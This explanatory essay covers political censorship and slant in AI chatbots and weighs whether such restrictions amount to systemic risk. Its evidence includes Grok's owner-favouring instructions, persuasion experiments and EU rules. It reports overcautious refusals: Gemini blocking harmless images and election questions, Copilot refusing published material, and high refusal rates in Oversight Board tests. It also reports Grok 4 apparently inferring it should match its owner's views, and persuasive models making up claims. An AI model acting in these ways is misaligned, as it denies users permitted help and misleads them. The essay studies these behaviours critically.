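In February 2025, users who read Grok's visible reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk controls xAI, Grok's developer, and was then working for Trump's administration. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking, thinking it would help. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that the company removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

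In May 2025, Grok began answering posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that there is an organised effort to exterminate the country's white people. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but it didn't name the person. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review before anyone changed them, and monitor the system around the clock.

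Review only prevents harmful instructions if the reviewers object to them. Two months later, xAI itself added the instruction that preceded Grok's abuse of Turkish and Polish politicians. Users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had identified xAI as its developer and inferred that it should match the views of the company or its owner. If so, a model can favour a powerful person even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

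Google's best-known case began with an attempt to avoid bias. In February 2024, Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google then suspended all of Gemini's images of people, which also blocked harmless requests, such as a clinic's request for a drawing of a nurse. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He added that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore the function about six months later, starting with paying customers.

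Google attributed Gemini's limits on election questions to "an abundance of caution" and had the model send users to the company's search engine. Someone can lose their vote because of outdated voting information, so the concern was reasonable. But the limit lasted well beyond the 2024 elections. In March 2025, the technology site TechCrunch found that Gemini sometimes wouldn't name the sitting American president.

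Anthropic now uses a narrower remedy for the same risk. Claude.ai answers questions about voting but, for the American midterms, adds a banner that links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. Claude can also search the web, and in Anthropic's tests its models searched for 92% and 95% of questions about those elections. Web search has improved since 2023, so Google may not have had as good an option at first.

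Companies don't explain most refusals. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise published material about Lavender, an AI system that Israel has used to identify targets in Gaza. Copilot refused twice and referred to blocked content, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised it. One person's test can't show how often this happens, or whether Microsoft has a rule about the subject.

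### Is alignment itself censorship?

Wang and Göksel argue that all alignment is censorship, starting from the fact that post-training can remove a weapon recipe or a complaint about the government in the same way. They add that most discussion of AI safety is about dangerous models and dangerous users, which diverts attention from the companies and states that control the models. They also think American law gives AI companies a reason to be too cautious. It largely protects social media companies from liability for what their users post, but a provider that claims to produce its own content may be liable for it. When they wrote, people could share lock-picking guides on Instagram, but ChatGPT refused to explain lock-picking.

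The Grok cases support the part of this argument about power. One line added to Grok's instructions was enough to suppress criticism of two powerful men. This required no new technology, and users found the line only because xAI had left the instructions visible.

A defender of alignment can reply that two restrictions can use the same technique but differ in purpose and effect. On this view, a rule is acceptable if it prevents a real harm, not just criticism or embarrassment, treats all viewpoints alike, is open to public inspection, and blocks no more than necessary. These standards resemble the Article 19 conditions for states.

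OpenAI's rule on biological weapons meets most of these criteria. In its examples, the model may confirm that the United States regulates the Ebola virus as a dangerous pathogen, but may not explain how to grow a tiny sample of a pathogen into a larger supply. The rule is meant to prevent mass casualties, and it applies equally to supporters and opponents of a government. It is public, and the model refuses openly. It is less clear that the rule is proportionate, because OpenAI allows no exception for research or history, so a vaccine scientist could lose useful help. Anthropic, by contrast, lets life scientists apply for looser safeguards. As the lock-picking example suggests, a refusal also protects people less when the same steps are easy to find elsewhere. The rule is censorship in Wang and Göksel's broad sense, but that doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

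OpenAI's rule on targeted political persuasion does worse. It prohibits content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, and OpenAI justifies the rule by citing its models' growing ability to persuade. The rule applies to every party and cause, and OpenAI has published it with examples. But some of the forbidden examples are ordinary politics. One is a request for ways to turn Indian voters against their government, which an opposition party has to find to win an election.

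In another example, a user asks for social media posts that stir anti-government feeling among young British adults by stressing their economic worries. In the approved reply, the model declines and offers posts about personal finance and the British economy for a broad audience. The Spec elsewhere permits political messages for a general audience, so the model could have offered to write one. The rule applies even when a user asks the model to change his own mind about a candidate. The model may give him general arguments but not tailor them to him, because someone else could pose as him to learn how to manipulate him.

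OpenAI's rule is probably too broad. Anthropic's rules on democratic processes show that a narrower one is possible, since they target deception and intimidation but don't forbid honest messages to a chosen group. OpenAI's rule may also unintentionally favour incumbents, because a government has other ways to reach voters, though there is no sign that a government asked for the rule. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes a later revision that added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

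### What the companies' tests measure

Anthropic tests Claude for political balance by checking whether it helps equally thoroughly with requests from different political sides. Claude would score badly if it wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It has published the method and the questions.

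A second test covers both misuse and needless refusal. It includes 300 harmful election requests, such as those asking for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as those asking for campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one. In longer simulated conversations about running an influence campaign, the scores fell to 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet.

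In October 2025, OpenAI tested its own models for political bias. It wrote about 500 questions based on American party platforms and cultural disputes, in versions that ranged from emotionally conservative to emotionally liberal, according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of bias. The full article objects that OpenAI never defines bias. The test checks whether ChatGPT expresses opinions of its own, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers only one side, so a model could avoid all three and still leave out an important fact.

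Independent results are less favorable. In a 2025 study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of them, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. The study measured how readers perceived the answers, which can differ from how accurate the answers were, and it used older models than Anthropic's 2026 figures did.

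The Oversight Board's experiment found a problem that these company tests aren't designed to detect. A model can treat American conservatives and liberals equally and still refuse more often to criticise the King of Thailand than the King of the United Kingdom. Anthropic's near-perfect election scores therefore don't contradict the finding that an earlier Claude model refused 59% of requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive jurisdictions. The newer models may also have improved.

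Older figures on needless refusals are now of little use. Keary, a technology journalist, cites a 2024 study by the think tank Future of Free Speech in which chatbots refused 40% of 140 prompts. The think tank blamed vague rules on hate speech and misinformation, but providers have since replaced those models and rewritten many of their rules. Anthropic has asked Future of Free Speech and two other organisations to help review how its models treat free expression. Their review could be a better check than the company's own scores if they can publish unfavourable results.

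### Who checks the companies

The Oversight Board wants providers to disclose government requests that affect a model's answers at any stage from training to use, and to explain how they responded. It also wants them to publish a policy for demands that conflict with human-rights law. The Board says users should get a specific notice when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer, and the notice should say which country's restriction was applied. It also says providers should look for harm to human rights at each stage, starting with the choice of training data, and share their findings with businesses that build on their models. Nicolas Suzor, a member of the Board, also calls for continuous assessment by independent experts.

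Social media companies such as Meta, Google and X already publish some information about government requests to remove content. Since 2024, Meta has told users whether a government request led to the removal of their post. Meta's Oversight Board also asked the company to count separately the requests in which officials cite Meta's own rules instead of national law. Otherwise, if a government had criticism removed under a company's spam or harassment policy, the removal would look like the company's own decision.

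AI providers do less, and each does different parts of it:

- **OpenAI** has the most specific promise about notices. If local law requires its model to leave something out, each affected answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The promise doesn't cover informal pressure, and OpenAI doesn't require businesses that build on its models to be equally transparent. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to make ChatGPT less objective on purpose, but outsiders can't verify this without seeing the messages.
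- **Anthropic** publishes the system prompts for Claude.ai, and its users get a notice when Fable 5's filters block a request.
- **xAI** began publishing Grok's prompts after the "white genocide" replies.
- **Google and Meta** have years of experience with reports on government requests for their older products, which they could extend to their models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed major government interventions (the American requests to limit GPT-5.6 and the order against Fable 5), and they also report government demands for users' data. But no major provider appears to publish a regular count of government requests to change a model's answers. Google's AI Principles and the original version of Claude's constitution, which sets out the model's values, refer to human rights, but this is much less than the examination at each stage that the Board recommends.

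Notices also have a technical limit. A provider knows which filter blocked an answer, so it can label the block, but it can't reliably label a refusal the model learned by accident in training. The model's own explanation may also be false. Only comparative testing can find those refusals. A provider could give every new model the Board's requests before launch and publish the refusal rates for each country. This would cost little compared with training the model.

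## Do restricted answers change what people know, believe or do?

Tests before launch can show how often a model refuses to answer, but not how those refusals affect people. Restrictions can do large social harm only if they change what people know, believe or do. Suppose police break up a strike and a user asks a chatbot about it. If the chatbot refuses or deflects, the user may never learn what happened. The chatbot may also give a slanted account that blames foreign agents, or refuse to help with a petition for the strikers.

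Recent experiments mostly concern slanted answers. The best evidence on missing information is older than chatbots and comes from research on China's internet.

### Censorship as friction

The political scientist Margaret Roberts, who worked with King and Pan on the 2013 study of Chinese censors, describes three types of censorship in her book *Censored*: fear, friction and flooding. According to New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"*, fear means threatening to punish people who spread or read forbidden material. Friction means making information take more time or money to reach, for instance by blocking a website so that readers need special software. Flooding means publishing other material that distracts people or dilutes the forbidden message.

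In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts compares friction, which makes information harder to reach, to a tax. People who badly want the information can still get it, but most people won't bother. A journalist will pay for software to get around the block, but someone with a job, children and a mild interest in politics will read something else. Governments also have reasons not to block everything, because heavy repression can backfire and deprive rulers of information about their own population. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts told Farrell that friction and flooding (burying information under other content) redirect internet users without making the censorship obvious.

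A chatbot's refusal is a mild form of friction, since the user can rephrase the question, try another model or search the web. A reframed answer is closer to flooding, because it gives the user plenty of other material to read.

### Free access to blocked news in Beijing

The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested what happens when censored information becomes easier to reach. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018), a draft of a paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2019, describes their experiment with 1,807 students at two Beijing universities from November 2015 to April 2017. Chen and Yang set aside 331 students who already used software to get around the Great Firewall and randomly assigned the other 1,476 to groups.

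Of these, 963 students received such software free for 18 months, and 650 of them also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. They got newsletters about blocked news sites for the first two months and four quizzes over the next two. Each quiz paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition. The other 513 students got no software, but most received the same encouragement so that Chen and Yang could check whether encouragement alone had an effect.

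Only 55% of the students who got the software without encouragement activated it. Students didn't simply ignore free offers, since 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account activated it within a week. Fewer than 5% of those who actively used the software regularly visited foreign news sites, and the newsletters made little difference. Once the quizzes began, encouraged students who had activated the software read the *New York Times* for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and many kept reading after the payments stopped. About 23% of the encouraged students later paid to keep their access.

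The reading changed what students knew and believed. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the published paper, reports that awareness of protests such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement rose by 42.4%. Students with this exposure trusted the Chinese government 21.3% less than those without it and were 64% more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad. They did not become more likely to plan to protest, according to the draft. Across all these outcomes, access and encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile.

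Some of the knowledge spread to roommates. When a student who read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that this spread is too weak for free access alone to inform the whole student population, but that free access combined with encouragement for everyone would. Yang told the American Economic Association that people had long treated censorship as a matter of supply, and that "we need to tell people where to look."

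This is strong evidence that censored information can change beliefs, because Chen and Yang assigned access at random and tracked what students actually read for over a year. But the students were elite, and about a quarter dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in each experimental group. The *New York Times* also differs from Chinese newspapers in both tone and facts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of missing information from the effect of slant.

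Most of these students never looked for foreign news, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a banned protest has already shown some interest in it. A censor may therefore be less able to rely on low demand when people ask chatbots direct questions.

### Conversations with slanted models

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to GPT-3.5. The researchers had secretly instructed some versions of the model to be liberal, some conservative and some neutral. Participants asked about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They then acted as a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

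Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Opinions on the obscure topics also mostly moved towards the model's side, even when it was not the participant's own. One exception was topics that liberals tend to support. The neutral model, which had not been told to take sides, moved both parties towards the liberal position on these topics, so the liberal model had no additional effect.

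Participants who noticed the bias were influenced as much as the others, while those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. These comparisons show only correlations, because Fisher and colleagues could not randomly assign people to notice the bias or to know more about AI.

On the obscure topics, 80.7% of participants' first questions asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion. People can therefore absorb a slant while looking for basic facts. But the slanted models could both argue for a side and leave things out, and the experiment doesn't show how much each influenced participants.

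### Writing assistants with opinions

A model can also influence people by finishing their sentences. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose AI assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. The original paper, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), calls the change of opinion "likely transient".

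Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and their colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting by people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the views in the assistant's suggestions. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the change at about half a point on a five-point scale and says it occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text.

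Warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not prevent the change, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The suggestions also had more effect than ready-made arguments for the same position, possibly because people persuade themselves when they write an opinion in their own words. Writers interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026) felt in control of their text even when they accepted opinionated suggestions, which fits this explanation.

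### How strong persuasion is, and how long it lasts

The largest of these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), measures how persuasive a model can be when it tries to persuade. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for a median of about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

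In the first experiment, the AI models raised agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it keep its messages as short as theirs and write as slowly. Under those limits, it made 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well whether or not the claims were accurate, and people were poor at recognising when their partner made things up.

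In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of these people again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation with an AI can therefore have a small effect that lasts for months. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, which matters for people who consult the same chatbot every day.

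The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

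### What a refusal might do

These experiments show that models can change opinions by arguing for a position or suggesting words, but not that a refusal changes anyone's beliefs. If the number of claims matters as much as Hackenburg and colleagues think, a bare refusal should persuade hardly anyone, because it makes no claims about the subject. A reframed answer seems more likely to persuade, since it can make many claims for one side. State-influenced answers also hide their origin. Waight and colleagues warn that a model can "launder" government-manipulated text into apparently objective prose, but their studies measured models' answers, not readers' beliefs.

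A limited search found no experiment that measured what users knew or believed after a model withheld political facts. The closest is *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), in which Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 Americans 18 questions with prepared answers. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the answers were refusals, and the rest were a mix of true and false. Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. A short explanation made refusals more acceptable when there were two, but not significantly so when there were four.

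Refusals also didn't change how accurate participants thought the other answers were, so a user who is refused an answer may still trust the model's other answers. But Nahar and colleagues left out politics and measured how people rated answers, not what they later believed. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) also found that users rate direct refusals far below full answers, but it has the same limit.

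These ratings could still affect what companies build. If a company trains its model on users' preferences, the company may find that people are happier with a confident official account than with an honest refusal. That would be a commercial reason for models to reframe more and refuse less, as some Qwen models have done.

The harm a refusal does depends on what the user does next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot refuses to tell 1,000 people about a strike. If 700 of them find the facts elsewhere, 300 remain uninformed. If the facts would have changed the opinions of one in ten of those 300, the refusals affect 30 people's opinions. Fewer people might look elsewhere after a reframed answer, because they would think they already had the facts. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a limited search found no study of whether people consult another source after a refusal. An experiment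 could measure them by randomly giving people a full answer, a refusal or a reframed answer, recording where they look next, and testing their knowledge the same day and months later.

Usage figures show only how many people such answers could reach. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics, but these people may also get information from newspapers, television and friends. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues, which reports that conversations with AI increase political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. If so, someone who searches the web after a chatbot refuses to answer may lose little, unless the search engine withholds the same facts, as it may in China.

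A notice that something is missing might encourage people to look elsewhere, which is one reason for the notices the Oversight Board recommends. The evidence from older media is mixed. The Beijing students largely ignored newsletters telling them that foreign media reported sensitive events differently. But when China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got software to reach it and then visited other blocked sites for the first time, according to research that Chen and Yang cite. Some of the Beijing students also spent much more time on *The Economist* after they realised that China had blocked it. Notices may therefore work best for people who already wanted the withheld information.

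### When the model won't help with a task

None of these experiments tested what happens when a chatbot refuses to help with a task such as organising a petition. The theory of friction suggests that a refusal would mainly stop people with a passing interest, since a committed organiser can write a flyer without a chatbot. Losing the less committed could still weaken a protest, which needs many people who each do a little. But writing a flyer is only a small part of organising a protest, and in a repressive state the danger of arrest is a greater obstacle. The Beijing experiment is a further reason not to assume that refusals would reduce protest, since students there learned more and trusted the government less but did not become more willing to protest.

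Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which AI persuaded people to sign petitions and donate money. Changes in attitude did not necessarily come with changes in behaviour, and conversations packed with information, which change attitudes most, were less effective at getting people to act. The petition and donation results suggest that a capable model could help campaigns that are allowed to use it and put those it refuses at a disadvantage. However, the study tested only people an AI tried to persuade, so it doesn't show how losing AI help affects organisers.

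Such organisers may also be able to switch models easily. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every protest flyer the Oversight Board requested, so someone whom Claude refused could have got one from Gemini within minutes. Switching works only while at least one other model fulfils the same request.

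## When would restricted answers be a systemic risk?

A user refused by one chatbot can ask another within minutes, but if every available model refuses, a whole population may have to go without the answer. The term "systemic risk" can express this difference, but finance and two European laws each define it differently, so a restriction can count as systemic under one definition and not another.

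### Three meanings of systemic risk

In finance, a risk is systemic when many institutions share the same exposure and can therefore fail together. Suppose three banks each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same year about once in 8,000 years. If all three hold the same bad mortgages and can only fail together, it happens about once in 20 years. Each bank's chance of failing is still 5%, but when one fails, the other two fail with it, so customers can't move their money to either of them.

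The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk for general-purpose models in Article 3(65). The risk must come from the models' "high-impact capabilities" and significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. Palumbo (2026) points out in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that a model with few customers can still pose a systemic risk under this law if it is capable enough.

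The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which applies to online services, lists systemic risks that the largest platforms and search engines must assess, but does not formally define the term. One risk listed in Article 34 is "any actual or foreseeable negative effects for the exercise of fundamental rights", and the rights it names include freedom of expression and information. Under this law, harm to free expression is therefore a systemic risk even if it leads to no further harm.

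Palumbo argues that the two European meanings differ little in practice, because both laws address large-scale harm to society and protect largely the same interests. But the difference could matter for restricted answers. Suppose a popular chatbot refuses to criticise a king while its rivals do so freely. The Digital Services Act could count this as a systemic risk because of the chatbot's size. The AI Act fits less well, because a model doesn't need advanced capabilities to refuse. The risk isn't systemic in the financial sense, because the rivals don't fail at the same time.

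### ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot with that status. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to the end of March, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. That is about a third of the EU's population.

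OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess systemic risks at least once a year and before adding any function likely to affect them critically. It must then take measures against those risks, undergo a yearly independent audit and keep a public archive of advertisements. Fines can reach 6% of global annual turnover. The Commission supervises OpenAI together with Ireland's media regulator, according to Erkul Dayanc's *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (2026). The designation doesn't mean OpenAI has done anything wrong.

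Outside researchers may benefit most from ChatGPT’s designation under the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA). Once the resulting duties start to apply in January 2027, vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and assess the company’s measures against those risks (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). They could ask which political questions ChatGPT declines, and how often. So far, researchers have had to write test questions themselves and guess how closely these resemble what people ask.

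It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and treats it as a search engine because it can search the web, but many conversations involve no search. A question about yesterday's strike would probably trigger a search and fall under the duties, whereas a request for a protest flyer might not. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess.

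OpenAI also has duties under the AI Act. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that the two sets of duties don't match neatly. But Palumbo notes that when a company builds a model into a designated service, meeting the Digital Services Act's risk duties generally counts as meeting the AI Act's too, unless significant new risks appear.

### A test with five conditions

None of these definitions was written for refusals, but together they suggest factors to look for. One factor in both European laws is how many people a service or model reaches. The financial definition adds whether the alternatives fail at the same time. How long the harm lasts also depends on whether people notice the restriction, since they can't correct it otherwise, and on how hard it is to undo, since some restrictions are hard to undo even after someone notices them.

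| Condition | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Wide reach | Do many people or products depend on the restricted models? |
| Similar restrictions | Do models from different providers withhold the same things? |
| Few substitutes | Is it hard to get the answer or the help anywhere else? |
| Low visibility | Would users fail to notice that something is missing? |
| Difficulty of reversal | Would the restriction last long after someone decided to end it? |

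A restriction that has limited reach, differs between models, or leaves users with good substitutes may still violate someone's rights, but the harm stays local. Whether a restriction is visible and how easily it can be reversed affect the amount of damage more than whether the harm spreads. If every chatbot openly refused to discuss an election for one day, the restriction would be systemic but brief.

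### What research on monoculture has found

Whether different models withhold the same things is part of a broader question about algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same system. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a crop that every farmer has planted. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the worry that if every institution uses the same model, they will all make the same errors, and having many institutions will no longer protect anyone.

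Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. Each employer may do best by choosing the most accurate hiring algorithm. But if they all choose the same one, they all reject the same good applicants, and the overall result can be worse than with less accurate but independent judgements (summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026). Other researchers extended the concern to different models that share components or training data.

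Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. For 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

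Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if every employer ranked them at random.

These comparisons depend on how much agreement is expected by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two students who have never met may fall for the same trick question. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two sets of questions and allowed for how hard each question is. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. The correction is more persuasive because Nikhil Garg also worked on the earlier study.

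But Jo and colleagues also found that inferring a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong can hide a real monoculture. If all the models share a blind spot, this method counts the question as hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated. The similarity appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models for comparison.

Open-ended answers raise the same problem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests that each had many possible good answers. They scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Pairs from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, and some contained identical phrases.

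Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request score high on similarity. Even answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Pairs in the original study still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remained. When the researchers asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the answers compared time to a river. The rest contained many other ideas, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

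None of these studies measured refusals, which need a different comparison. If every model refused to write a flyer against Xi Jinping, a researcher could attribute the agreement to the subject's sensitivity, just as Jo and colleagues attribute shared mistakes to difficulty, and conclude that the models are independent. That would help explain the refusals, but the user still couldn't get the flyer from any model. To judge systemic risk, researchers therefore need to know how often all the available models refuse the same request, whatever the reason.

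### Three models and one request

In the Oversight Board's experiment with ten governments, GPT-5.2 refused 24% of requests for protest flyers and satirical poems about restrictive jurisdictions, Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59%. A determined user could ask all three.

If the models refuse independently, all three refuse 0.24 × 0.30 × 0.59 of the requests, or 4.2%. If GPT-5.2 refuses only requests that the other two also refuse, all three refuse 24%, which is the maximum because GPT-5.2 fulfils the rest. At the same refusal rates, more overlap can therefore leave the user without help almost six times as often. If the user also tries Gemini 3 Flash, which refused none of these requests, the figure falls to zero in both cases.

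Many people use only one chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of users have GPT-5.2, 20% have Gemini 3 Pro and 20% have Claude Sonnet 4, and that nobody switches. The models then refuse 32.2% of all requests (0.6 × 24% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.2 × 59%). This figure doesn't depend on whether the models refuse the same requests, and adding a fourth model that nobody tries doesn't change it. If Claude had the 60% share and the other two had 20% each, the models would refuse 46.2%.

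Real users probably fall in between. If half of the users who were refused asked the other two models, between 18.2% and 28.1% of requests would still fail. The failure rate can therefore depend as much on people's willingness to switch models as on how often each model refuses.

The Board doesn't report how often Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick all refused the same request, but its counts for flyers about named leaders allow an estimate. Across the nine leaders with counts for all three models, Claude refused 58% of the flyers, and Gemini and Llama each refused 24%. If these refusals were independent, all three models would refuse the same flyer only 3.5% of the time. But all three usually refused flyers about Xi Jinping and the King of Thailand, while only Claude refused those about President Erdogan. If repeated attempts at a flyer about the same leader vary by chance,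 all three would refuse about 17% of the flyers, which is much closer to the maximum possible overlap of 24% than to 3.5%. Nine leaders are a small sample, but the refusals clearly cluster around certain rulers.

The Board chose the requests in the example, and nobody knows how often people make such requests. The Board's rates may also not hold for consumer apps or newer models. A user who is refused can ask the same model again, which would often work with Gemini 3 Pro, since it refused only three of five requests for flyers about Xi. The example also counts every refusal equally, whether it blocks a joke or the only account of a massacre, and it leaves out slanted answers.

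### How the evidence stands on each condition

There is strong evidence that AI models reach many people. Besides ChatGPT's users in Europe, more than 700 million people in China use generative AI. The Oversight Board notes that the same model can power a company's own chatbot, a bank's customer service and an independent developer's app. A refusal trained into the model can therefore affect people who never chose that provider and don't know which model they are using. But the number of people a model reaches is only an upper limit on how many any one restriction affects, since most users never ask about, for example, Thai politics.

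The evidence on whether models have similar restrictions is mixed. All the models tested in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) refused more often on sensitive topics, but they differed in how often and how openly they refused. Noels and colleagues found that Claude and GPT refused questions about political figures most often in Chinese, whereas Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused them most often in Arabic. Pan and Xu found that refusal rates also vary widely among Chinese models.

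Of these conditions, a shortage of substitutes has the weakest evidence outside China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast fulfilled every request for flyers and satirical poems, and people can also turn to search engines, newspapers and open-weight models. In mainland China, the state blocks many foreign services, and domestic search engines are censored too. Few of the Beijing students who received free software for getting around the blocks used it to read foreign news.

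Users can tell when a model openly refuses to answer, but they may miss the omissions and slanted accounts that tests have found in Chinese models. When a product is built on another developer's model, users may mistake even an open refusal for a software fault.

How hard a restriction is to reverse depends mostly on where it is applied. xAI could delete a line from Grok's instructions within hours. A refusal trained into the weights takes longer to remove and persists in downloaded copies. The Board expects businesses that build on a model to find such restrictions much harder to override than their own rules. State propaganda in training text may last longest, because developers keep collecting the same copied articles from the web. Still, no study has followed a political restriction from its introduction to its removal.

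Mainland China comes closest to meeting all five conditions, mainly because the same state controls both the models and most of the alternatives to them. Elsewhere, the known refusals affect many people, but those people can still turn to other sources.

### Is "systemic" the right word?

The Digital Services Act already counts harm to free expression as a systemic risk, so people can make a legal case for applying the term to restricted answers. They can also argue that the substitutes are less secure than they seem. The zero in the worked example depends on Google and xAI keeping two models as permissive as they were in March 2026, and xAI has changed Grok's political behaviour several times at short notice. Supporters can also cite financial regulators, who examine what banks have in common without waiting for a crash.

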